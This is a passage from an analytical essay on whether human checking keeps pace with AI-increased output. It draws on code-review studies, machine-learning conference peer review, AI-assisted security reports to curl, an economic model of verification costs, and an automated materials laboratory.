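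Distrust doesn't reliably lead to checking either. Surveys of programmers, such as Stack Overflow's annual survey, ask whether people trust the accuracy of AI tools. Someone who answers "no" might read every line, run the code without reading it, or avoid AI altogether. O'Brien and colleagues collected 210 explanations from scientists who had never tried AI tools for programming or had given them up. Forty mentioned inaccurate output, and 41 said that the tools didn't save time, in some cases because they had to find and fix the errors. These scientists have no AI-written code to check. If the most distrustful people avoid the tools, a survey of all programmers will overstate distrust among those who use AI.

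## Code review when output triples

Most of the checking that programmers do on their own AI-assisted work leaves no record, but code review does, because the hosting site stores every approval and comment with its date. A study by He and colleagues used these records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company was producing about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Reviewers commented on a larger number of pull requests than before, but the share with a comment from a person almost halved, and the share that no person reviewed rose from about a tenth to about a third.

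### The effect of AI on output

The November 2026 version of the study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It uses a staggered difference-in-differences design to separate the effect of AI from other changes over that period. "Staggered" means that developers started using AI in different months. The method takes each developer's change in output after starting and subtracts the change among colleagues over the same months.

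Suppose a developer makes 20 requests a month, starts using AI in September and soon makes 27. Over the same months, colleagues who don't use AI go from 20 to 23. The company's target or a busy season could explain a rise to 23, so the method counts only the difference between 23 and 27, about 17%, as the effect of AI.

This estimate is right only if the developer would have kept pace with those colleagues without AI, an assumption called parallel trends. Output was flat in the months before people started using AI, which supports the assumption. But the method can't rule out that someone changed how they worked for another reason in the same month. Longer hours seem to explain at most a fifth of the gain, since developers went from 14 active days a month to 15.

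The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The simplest method gives an average gain of 42% after adoption, but its comparison group includes colleagues who started earlier and are still speeding up. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who haven't started, give gains of 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. The plain average, which includes all other causes, rose from 21 requests a month to 44.

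The median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. If requests had shrunk, a fall in the share that people reviewed might have meant little, because each unreviewed request would have contained fewer changes.

The study's design covers output but not review, for which it only describes how the whole company changed over time, with no comparison group. The target, the spread of coding agents and a new AI review system all arrived within months of each other, so the figures can't show which of them reduced human review.

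### Fewer comments per request, more in total

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. Output per developer roughly doubled, which implies that the number of active developers also grew to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers therefore kept pace with the number of developers, but because each developer produced more, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

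The share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around 50%. The share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, so at most 16% of the later requests had no review by either a human or an AI.

Multiplying these shares by the number of requests shows a different pattern. The next table starts from 100 requests before the growth. Its figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded and the calculation applies them to the overall growth in requests.

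| | Before | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With a comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many requests as before, but that estimate depends on the starting point. The share of merged requests with comments peaked at about 48% before the target, and measured from that peak, the growth is only about 1.4 times.

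There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, and each commented on about as many requests as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for reviews that produce comments, and they approved most of the extra requests without comment.

Nobody recorded how long the reviews took. If a review with a comment takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes five, then for every 100 requests the company used to make, total reviewing time rises from about 24 hours to 45, while the average per request falls from 14 minutes to nine. Total time would have fallen only if reviewers had almost halved the time they spent on each kind of review. To keep the average per request steady, they would have had to spend about 65% longer on each kind. This is possible, since the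 median request had grown by about three-quarters.

### How reviewers treated AI-authored requests

In some of the company's records, reviewers appear to have taken more trouble over AI-written code than over other code. The company labels requests that AI created, and He and colleagues compared these with other requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, AI-authored requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review. They were as likely as other requests to get a human review. Because they went through no more rounds of revision, He and colleagues interpret the extra comments as a sign that reviewers engaged more.

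Checking could still have fallen a lot despite this finding, because a comparison within the same month can't detect a change that affects all requests alike. If reviewers used to leave two comments on every request and now leave 1.09 on AI-authored requests and one on the rest, AI-authored requests get 9% more comments than the rest but only about half as many as before. By the end of the period, about 90% of requests were AI-authored, so the comparison is weak evidence of how review of the company's typical work had changed.

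AI-authored requests waited about 15% longer for a first review, so a busy queue may also explain part of the extra 20%. The AI-authored label may be misleading if developers give AI the safer changes, or if AI-authored changes are more complicated than their length suggests.

Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of merged requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge across the company. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Requests with human comments never returned to their earlier speed, but they became a much smaller share of the total. Late in the period, the company had begun to send some requests to AI review and automatic approval.

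There is less evidence for a similar problem at Salesforce, which makes business software. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that code volume grew by about 30% and that requests regularly exceeded 1,000 changed lines. Waiting times rose every quarter, yet the time spent reviewing the largest requests levelled off or fell. They conclude that reviewers had stopped engaging properly with those changes. Their article gives no figures for review time, and it promotes a review tool that Salesforce built in response.

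### What flat reverts can show

At the first company, the share of requests that were reverts declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 with heavy AI use, while requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8. If lighter review had let much worse code through, the share of reverts should have risen.

He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes after a merge. In the seven days after an AI-authored request was merged, the developer who opened it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than after other requests. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open one that added a new feature there. People who use AI heavily are busier in general, which may explain both increases, and the difference between them is too small to distinguish from chance.

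These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they could easily miss a smaller decline. Suppose teams revert 1% of the changes that a person has reviewed and 1.5% of the changes that nobody has reviewed. When the unreviewed share grows from 11% to 32%, the overall revert rate rises from about 1.06% to 1.16%. The company's monthly figures would barely change, even though unreviewed changes were being reverted 50% more often than reviewed ones.

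Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. Output was highest in the last months of the study, so faults in that work had the least time to appear. Coding agents may also have made developers less likely to undo a bad change if an agent can repair it in minutes. Bug-fix requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than requests of any other kind, but without the company's issue tracker the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. The search for repairs covered only fixes by the original author, so it would miss fixes by colleagues.

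The lack of change in reverts is equally weak evidence that the lost human reviews mattered. The tools may have made fewer errors per change, and the AI reviewer may have caught some of what people used to catch. The records don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Open-source AI projects

Open-source code is public, so researchers can study more than one company. Bodkin and colleagues (October 2026) analysed 2,135 repositories, the shared stores of a project's code, from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

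A request counted as AI-written if it carried a trace of an AI tool, such as a signature the tool adds automatically. By spring 2026, 17% of requests did. That is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace. Regular contributors with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much code as in early 2024, so some of them probably used AI too.

Human coverage of non-AI requests hardly changed between early 2024 (77–78%) and June 2026 (79%). Coverage of AI requests was 71% in June 2026, and the typical gap between the two groups over the whole later period was about eight percentage points.

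The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors. For example, suppose two projects have 100 AI requests each. Ten people run one and review 80% of its requests, while one person runs the other, where half get a review. Counting every request equally gives 65% coverage, but weighting the projects by their contributors gives 77%. With this weighting, the actual figures for June 2026 were 78% for both AI and non-AI requests. The gap therefore seems to come from projects with many AI requests and few people, not from most developers habitually approving AI code without review.

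Bodkin and colleagues separately analysed 42 high-volume accounts, whose share of merged requests rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in spring 2026. People reviewed about half of these accounts' requests at the start and only 20% by June 2026.

Across all groups, coverage fell from about 76% to 68%. In the 332 repositories active throughout, however, it rose from about 76% to 78%, so established projects did not start letting in a larger share of their code without human review. The overall fall comes from projects that were missing or nearly inactive in early 2024.

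### Comments per thousand lines

Reviewers left fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines in the requests they reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 1.82 for non-AI requests (46% of the earlier level) and 1.44 for AI requests (36%). Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

Larger changes can halve the number of comments per line even when reviewers put in the same effort. A reviewer might spend 30 minutes on a 400-line change and leave two comments, a rate of five per thousand lines. An AI tool later writes a similar feature in 800 lines. If the reviewer again spends 30 minutes and leaves two comments, the rate falls to 2.5. Even if the reviewer spends 45 minutes and leaves three comments, the rate falls to 3.75.

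The published totals make it possible to separate the size of changes from the number of comments.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, non-AI | June 2026, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per reviewed request fell by about a quarter, much less than the headline figures suggest. Most of the fall in the rate came from requests growing larger, by about 65% for non-AI requests and 110% for AI ones.

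Whether a longer change needs more review depends on what the extra lines contain. The line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which few people would read line by line. If the extra lines are new logic, 30 minutes on 800 lines is a shallower check than 30 minutes on 400, even though the time per change is the same.

The remaining fall of a quarter is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't directly measure attention either. Reviewers may have found less to object to, or AI reviewers may have raised the small points first. The comment counts also leave out any summary a reviewer writes for the whole request. The decline was already under way in October 2025, when non-AI requests averaged 1.33 comments and only about 3% of requests showed a trace of AI. Without figures for the preceding 18 months, the study can't show when the decline began.

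### Who does the extra reviewing

A few people may end up doing the extra reviewing. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022, before and after the first limited release of GitHub Copilot. Copilot then suggested code as the programmer typed and was far less capable than today's agents. It officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, so the researchers compared projects in the supported languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++.

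After the release, the most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, and their own commits (saved units of code changes) fell by 19%. Less active contributors produced more. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more commits after submission, which suggests slightly more rework. If a core contributor had spent ten hours a week coding and five reviewing, and those hours changed in line with these counts, reviewing would have risen from 33% to about 40% of that time. Checking can therefore take up a larger share of a person's working time even when the amount of checking grows only a little.

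Some of the 19% drop might have happened without Copilot. Xu and colleagues identified core contributors by how much they had done before the release, and people chosen for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy afterwards. The published model has no separate term for how core contributors would have changed without Copilot. The rise in reviewing is harder to explain this way, because a general drop in activity should have reduced reviews too. Xu and colleagues also could not observe who used Copilot, and they counted reviews without measuring their depth.

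Other evidence points the other way. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Manuel Hoffmann and others which found that access to Copilot shifted developers from managing projects towards coding. As the earlier discussion of enjoyable tasks would predict, maintainers with a better tool may prefer to write code, unless a growing number of requests from other people forces them to deal with those instead.

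### From code to releases

If a team refuses to merge unreviewed work, extra code waits in the queue and review coverage stays high. Output would then rise much less at the end of the process than at the beginning. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both interactive and autonomous agents made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

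Interactive agents alone raised the number of lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines material from the stage before with human effort. AI-generated work counts for nothing until somebody has reviewed it, except where AI has fully automated a stage. If material from the stage before grows by a factor A while human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

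(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly output responds to a small change in incoming material, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra material can make up for a lack of human effort. The paper's estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that material and human effort are poor substitutes.

If θ were 0.5, an invented value, tripling the amount of code would raise output at the next stage by only 24%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. With the same θ but σ equal to 1, tripling the code would raise output by 73%.

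The figures are consistent with a shortage of reviewers but don't prove one. The researchers inferred σ from how the gains shrink along the chain, without measuring anyone's reviewing time. The scarce input could instead be deciding what to build, and some teams release on a fixed schedule however much code they have. AI tools may also write more lines for the same feature. Fewer releases per line don't show that releases are better checked, because the study didn't measure quality directly. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use, which could reflect poor apps or the difficulty of getting noticed.

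### Where the studies agree

All the evidence on review counts suggests that when output grows, people review more in total, but reviewing grows less than the amount of code. In the open-source repositories that stayed active throughout, people reviewed about 1.6 times as many requests a month in June 2026 as in early 2024. At the company with the doubling target, people commented on about 1.7 times as many requests, and Microsoft's core contributors reviewed slightly more even with an early autocomplete tool.

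Review coverage fell by 21 percentage points at the company but held steady in established open-source projects. The two settings were under very different pressure. Merged requests grew 3.1 times at the company and only about 1.5 times in the open-source projects. About 90% of the company's requests were labelled as involving AI, while about 16% of the open-source requests carried a trace of it. The company had also set a target for merged requests and had an AI reviewer to fall back on. The data don't show whether open-source coverage would also fall if output there tripled, or hold because the projects insist on a human review.

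Human reviewers wrote less in both sets of records. At the company, the share of human-reviewed requests that got a comment fell from 44% to 31% by April 2026. In the open-source projects, comments per reviewed request fell by about a quarter. Requests were getting longer at the same time, which makes this the best sign in these studies that the typical human review has become shallower. It is still indirect, because none of the studies timed reviewers or counted the errors they missed.

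## Too few checkers: peer review and open submissions

A company whose reviewers fall behind can slow down its own programmers, but a conference cannot stop researchers from writing papers, and a volunteer software project cannot stop strangers from looking for faults in its code. Someone else, usually unpaid, has to check whatever they submit. AI makes submissions easier to produce, but training a qualified checker still takes years. Submissions to one of the largest machine-learning conferences more than tripled between 2021 and 2026. The maintainers of curl, a widely used internet program, received so many security reports that they stopped accepting them for a month.

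### The cost of making and the cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, models the shortage of checkers for the whole economy. For each kind of task, it compares the cost of automating the work with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying a result is

w × t / S

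where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's stock of experience. For a compiler error, t is a few milliseconds. For an investment in a start-up, it is years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict an outcome without waiting for it, but experienced people also earn more. If doubling S triples w, verification costs 50% more.

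A firm automates a task if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It pays for checking the result only if checking costs less than a budget, B, which depends on what the task is worth. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | Verification is affordable | Verification costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is cheap | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Automation is expensive | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

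The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. It can be zero even when firms can cheaply automate tasks that nobody can afford to verify. Suppose that machines can cheaply do 60 out of 100 kinds of task and people can afford to verify 60, but only 40 are in both groups. That leaves 20 kinds that machines can do cheaply but nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and treat those 20, which they call the runaway risk zone, as the source of danger.

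A firm may profit from releasing unverified work in that zone. In an invented example, using AI for a task saves the firm 100 compared with paying a person who makes no mistakes. A check that catches every error costs 150. One AI result in 20 contains an error that does 4,000 worth of damage, of which the firm pays 1,000. Errors therefore cost the firm 50 per task on average, so it gains 50 by releasing the work unchecked and would lose 50 by checking it. The firm skips the check, although the expected total damage of 200 is twice what it saves by using AI. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would employ the person instead.

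In the model, the waste from AI work across the whole economy is (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of AI work, s is the share that people can verify, and τ is how closely the AI follows what people want. With 1,000 units of work, 70% of it verifiable and τ at 0.9, the waste is 30 units. This formula counts all verifiable work as sound, but checkers miss errors, as the mammography studies showed, so it understates the waste even if the rest of the model is right.

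### Can checking get cheaper?

In the paper, the cost of verification can change. Better monitoring tools can shorten t, simulated practice can raise S, and making firms liable for damage can raise B. But the prediction that the gap will widen depends heavily on how the paper defines verification. Catalini and colleagues count any check a machine can carry out, such as an automated test, as production. Under that definition, verification stays expensive however many checks software takes over, because automated checks are excluded. An estimate of whether a team can handle more code should include them.

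The time until the truth is known is also a poor guide to how much work checking takes. A referee might find a faulty step in a paper in two hours, even if the paper's importance won't be clear for ten years. The model includes the wait in the work of checking because the checker stays responsible for the result. But one person can be responsible for many results at once, so a longer wait doesn't take up proportionately more working time.

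The model applies better to checks that need experience and that nobody has yet automated. Those checks depend on the supply of experienced people, which the paper predicts will shrink.

### Where future checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues call this prediction the missing junior loop. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if machines take over the routine work of junior employees, fewer of them will become experts. In the simpler version of the model, experience changes over time by

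routine work + deliberate practice − d × S

where the first two terms are shares of a person's time and d is the rate at which experience fades.

If d is 0.1 a year and people spend 80% of their time on routine work, experience settles at 8. If AI cuts routine work to 30% and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls to 3, and at the same wage each check costs 2.7 times as much. After seven years, experience is still about 5.5, so a firm could stop training juniors and notice little for a long time.

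This equation makes the strong assumption that time spent checking adds nothing to experience, but code reviewers learn about a program while they review it. If checking taught people as much as doing the work, juniors could switch from doing the work to checking it and still become experts.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning by giving 52 software developers a task that involved a new programming library, a package of ready-made code, and randomly choosing who could use AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the AI users didn't finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI user would do worse than a randomly chosen non-user about 70% of the time.

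With only 52 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Those who handed the task to the AI scored lowest. That fits the idea that people learn by doing the work, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who delegated may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. The experiment also covered only one task, and it can't show whether people who use AI for years become worse at checking, or whether they catch up once they need the skill.

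The evidence on jobs is less directly related to checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. A junior hired in 2026 would become a senior reviewer only in the 2030s, so it is too early to observe how reduced hiring affects checking. Employers could keep hiring juniors and give them unsold practice work, as hospitals and law schools do with simulated cases, but somebody would have to pay for it.

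### A queue near its limit

Even a small shortage of checkers can cause long delays. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 items a day, items arrive at random, and some take much longer to check than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its check is

1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

in days.

| Arrivals a day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to finish | Average number of unfinished items |
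|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

The last row has only 10% more arrivals than the one above it, but ten times the delay. Each check still takes a tenth of a day on average, so an item spends almost all of its ten days waiting. The delay grows because a reviewer with nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. When the reviewer has hardly any spare time, a backlog from one bad week can last for months. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by two items a day and never clears.

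When 9.9 items arrive a day, small changes greatly reduce the average time. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 items a day to 11 or turning away a tenth of the arrivals cuts it to 0.9 days. Spending a tenth less time on each item does slightly better than either. A reviewer can do that without anyone's permission, and the queue data won't show it, so a reviewer who keeps up with a growing load may be doing it by reading less.

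People who submit papers have little reason to consider the review queue or the hours reviewers will spend on their work. Suppose that getting a paper accepted is worth 100 hours of work to its author. If preparing the paper takes 40 hours, the effort is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 40%. If AI cuts the preparation to five hours, the chance only has to be above 5%.

### Reviewing at the machine-learning conferences

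Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, an average of 24% a year, and then by 42% to 30,709 in 2026. ICLR submissions grew from about 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). Arbuzov and colleagues cite an expectation that ICLR 2027 will receive more than 60,000. *Rejoinder* (2026) gives 26,600 valid submissions for ICML 2026, more than twice the 2025 number according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026).

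AI can't be the only reason ICLR submissions have grown. They were already rising quickly before chatbots could help anyone write a paper, because the field was expanding. The recent acceleration is consistent with AI adding papers, but submission counts alone can't distinguish extra papers by existing authors from papers by newcomers.

About three people review each paper. If a proper review takes two hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, NeurIPS 2026 needed about 184,000 hours of reviewing, or 92 years of full-time work. Three-quarters of those hours would have gone to papers that the conference rejected. Because all the papers arrive by one deadline and authors expect decisions on a set date, conferences can't take longer to review when submissions increase. They have to find more reviewers, or the reviewers have to spend less time on each paper.

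The potential supply of reviewers grows too, because every paper has authors who could review someone else's, but people with a record of publishing in the field are scarce. ICLR asks authors to provide such a reviewer, and by its own count about a fifth of its 2026 submissions came without one. The people who supervise reviewers are also overloaded. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) points out that few senior area chairs, who oversee decisions on large groups of papers, could read all the papers and reviews in their charge. It predicts that each paper will get less attention as the number of papers rises, but it bases this on workload and doesn't measure attention.

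The best test of whether growth has made decisions worse comes from NeurIPS, which in 2014 and again in 2021 had two separate committees review the same sample of that year's submissions. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three quarters of the first's choices. The committees agreed about as often in 2021 as in 2014, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold.

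That counts against a simple link between volume and unreliable decisions. But submissions have more than tripled again since 2021, and agreement between committees doesn't measure how many errors they find. Two careless committees could agree because they both like well-written papers. The 2014 result also shows that conference reviewing was unreliable long before AI-written papers, so returning to the old amount of checking would not make it reliable.

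Reviewers could catch invented references with a quick search. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites a report from GPTZero, which makes AI-text detection software, of more than 50 "hallucinations" in papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Because the report covers submissions, it can't show how many such errors survive review. The paper's title refers to a different weakness, which affects any conference that accepts a fixed share of submissions. At a 25% acceptance rate, 4,000 worthless papers, which automated research agents could produce cheaply, create 1,000 extra places. If reviewers correctly reject all 4,000, those places go to other papers that would otherwise have been rejected.

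### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to the small team that maintains it. During 2025, so many people sent in worthless reports written with AI that the team stopped paying rewards for genuine ones on February 1, 2026.

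Then the reports got better. In April, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them now involved AI. Between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

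Better reports increased the maintainers' workload. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), written after a meeting in late May, Stenberg said reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, more than one a day. He was spending almost all his working days on them. For each one, he had to check the claim and judge how serious it was. If the fault was real, he also had to write a fix, find out when it had entered the code, and draft a public warning.

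When a larger share of reports are real, maintainers can have more work, because real reports take longer to handle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes two hours to dismiss a false report and 12 to deal with a real one. If 5% of 100 reports are real, they take 250 hours. If the number doubles to 200 and 15% are real, they take 700. Much of the extra time is spent on correction, not verification, but the same few people do both, so they have less time to check everything else. Unlike junk reports, though, each confirmed report identifies a flaw that the maintainers can remove.

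Whether a report is a false alarm can depend on what it claims. On November 5, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 vulnerability reports at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The last had the facts backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real bugs, but only five were right to call them security problems. The maintainers had also raised their standard for calling a flaw a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% in April.

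Most of the 45 concerned situations that no user had ever reported. But in September the same service had led to the discovery of one of the worst flaws in curl for years. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A team that skims a long list of trivial reports risks missing a serious one.

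### Limiting what comes in

Conferences have responded to the growing number of submissions partly by restricting who may submit and how much. For 2027, ICLR allows at most 20 papers per author, and CVPR, a computer-vision conference, allows 25. ICLR's cap will hardly reduce the reviewing load, because fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded 20 papers in the previous cycle. ICLR also has a rule for authors who have never published at a major conference: they may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

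Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the new-author rule and two stricter limits. Their model reproduces how often the NeurIPS committees agreed. The "best papers" in the table are the top 3% of all papers researchers write. New authors make up about 29% of the model's authors.

| Limit | Papers kept out | Best papers accepted | Blocked papers led by new authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91% | n/a |
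| ICLR's rule for new authors | 3.6% | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author with a past acceptance | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers for each lead author | 24% | 89% | 29% |

Reviewing hours fall by about the same percentage as the number of papers. Only the limit of two papers saves much work, because it makes authors choose between their own papers before anyone else reads them. A past acceptance is a poor filter in the model because unreliable reviewing decided who got one.

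The model gives new authors the same range of ability as everyone else. That may be fair to real newcomers, but it leaves out the case that worries conferences most, in which people with no record in the field use AI to submit large numbers of worthless papers. If that were happening, the rule for new authors would save more work and block fewer good papers than the simulation suggests.

curl's experience shows that the effect of a limit can be hard to predict. Less than two weeks after the rewards ended, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that reports had become less frequent but that it was too early to tell why, because the project had changed its reporting system at the same time. By April there were more reports than ever. Removing the money may have driven away people who sent junk, but it didn't discourage those with better tools. The improvement in AI models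 over those months could also explain the change in quality.

The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break that its announcement called the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing other people's proposed changes, which the security reports had pushed aside. The pause may have increased some kinds of checking. Stenberg knew of no attack that had resulted from it, but said it was too soon to be sure. If the serious flaw reported in September had been found on July 1, the finder would have had to wait until August 3 to report it.

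### Adding people who check

Requiring authors who submit papers to review others adds checkers and discourages weak submissions. In the earlier example, an author who needs five hours to prepare a paper submits it if the chance of acceptance is above 5%. If the author must also spend six hours reviewing for every submission, the chance has to be above 11%. It is hard to get careful work from people who review because they must. *Want Better ML Reviews?* proposes rewarding reviewers with credits, while ICML 2026 used penalties. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers after finding that about 1% of reviews had broken a ban on using AI that the reviewers had accepted.

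Arbuzov and colleagues would drop the requirement that reviewers have a publication record and have every submission supply a reader. Software could first reject papers that are unclear or contain basic errors. This step is optional, and they set it to reject 20%. Twenty readers then rank each remaining paper from a short summary, with each reader spending about six minutes per paper. Only the top 30% of all submissions get three full reviews. This takes 3.4 hours of reading per submission, compared with six today. In their simulation, papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10% have a 95.5% chance of acceptance, up from 74%.

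Twenty readers at six minutes each take two hours, the same as one full review. The design spreads that time over many people because averaging their rankings partly cancels out individual mistakes. But the twenty read only a summary, not the paper itself, so they can't notice a false calculation or an invented reference. An unsound paper with an attractive summary could reach the final stage and displace a sound one. The simulation also assumes that ranking a summary is as reliable as a full review is today, which nobody has measured. Authors whose papers fail before the final stage get no written comments.

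Experience at the ALMA observatory offers some support for using every applicant as a reader. ALMA receives far more requests for telescope time than it can grant, and it has applicants rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings followed the same broad patterns as those of expert panels and varied about as much between readers. ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. A proposal of a few pages is also easier to judge than a finished paper, whose claims may be wrong.

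curl has tried to find more checkers by working in public. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report less serious flaws on an open site where anyone can comment, test the claim or suggest a fix. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes more people will share it. The cost is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have a fixed version. The project keeps the most serious reports private for that reason, and more than 90% of recent submissions fell below that level.

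The curl project also asks people who send reports to do more of the checking themselves. Stenberg thinks a good report opens with a short explanation written by a person and includes a small program that demonstrates the flaw. A maintainer can run the program instead of reading pages of argument, and someone who can't write the explanation probably hasn't understood the problem. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also tells people not to paste in long AI-written text. These requests reduce the work each check takes. The model by Catalini, Hui and Wu allows for such reductions in principle but predicts that they will come too slowly.

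The most direct way to get more checking is to pay for it. curl sells support contracts, which fund some of its developers, and customers kept their full service during the July pause. Stenberg thought the pause might persuade other companies that depend on curl to sign up, but none did. He concluded that they weren't worried. They may also have expected to get the safer program for free if somebody else paid for the checking.

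## What it takes to check a machine-made discovery

A curl maintainer who receives a small program that triggers a flaw can run it and know within minutes that the flaw is real. Few discoveries can be checked so quickly. To check a laboratory's claim that it has made a new compound, a chemist has to study the measurements or make the compound again. A reader of a machine-learning paper has to judge whether the experiments answer the question, which can require someone who has worked on that question for months. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument, but people still have to make sure that the argument proves what they wanted to know.

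### New compounds from an automated laboratory

In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley, California, described a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Software trained on published papers proposed the recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products.

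The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each structure gives its own pattern of peaks. The powder from a furnace often contains several substances, and their patterns overlap. Machine-learning models predicted which substances were present. Another program then used a procedure called Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

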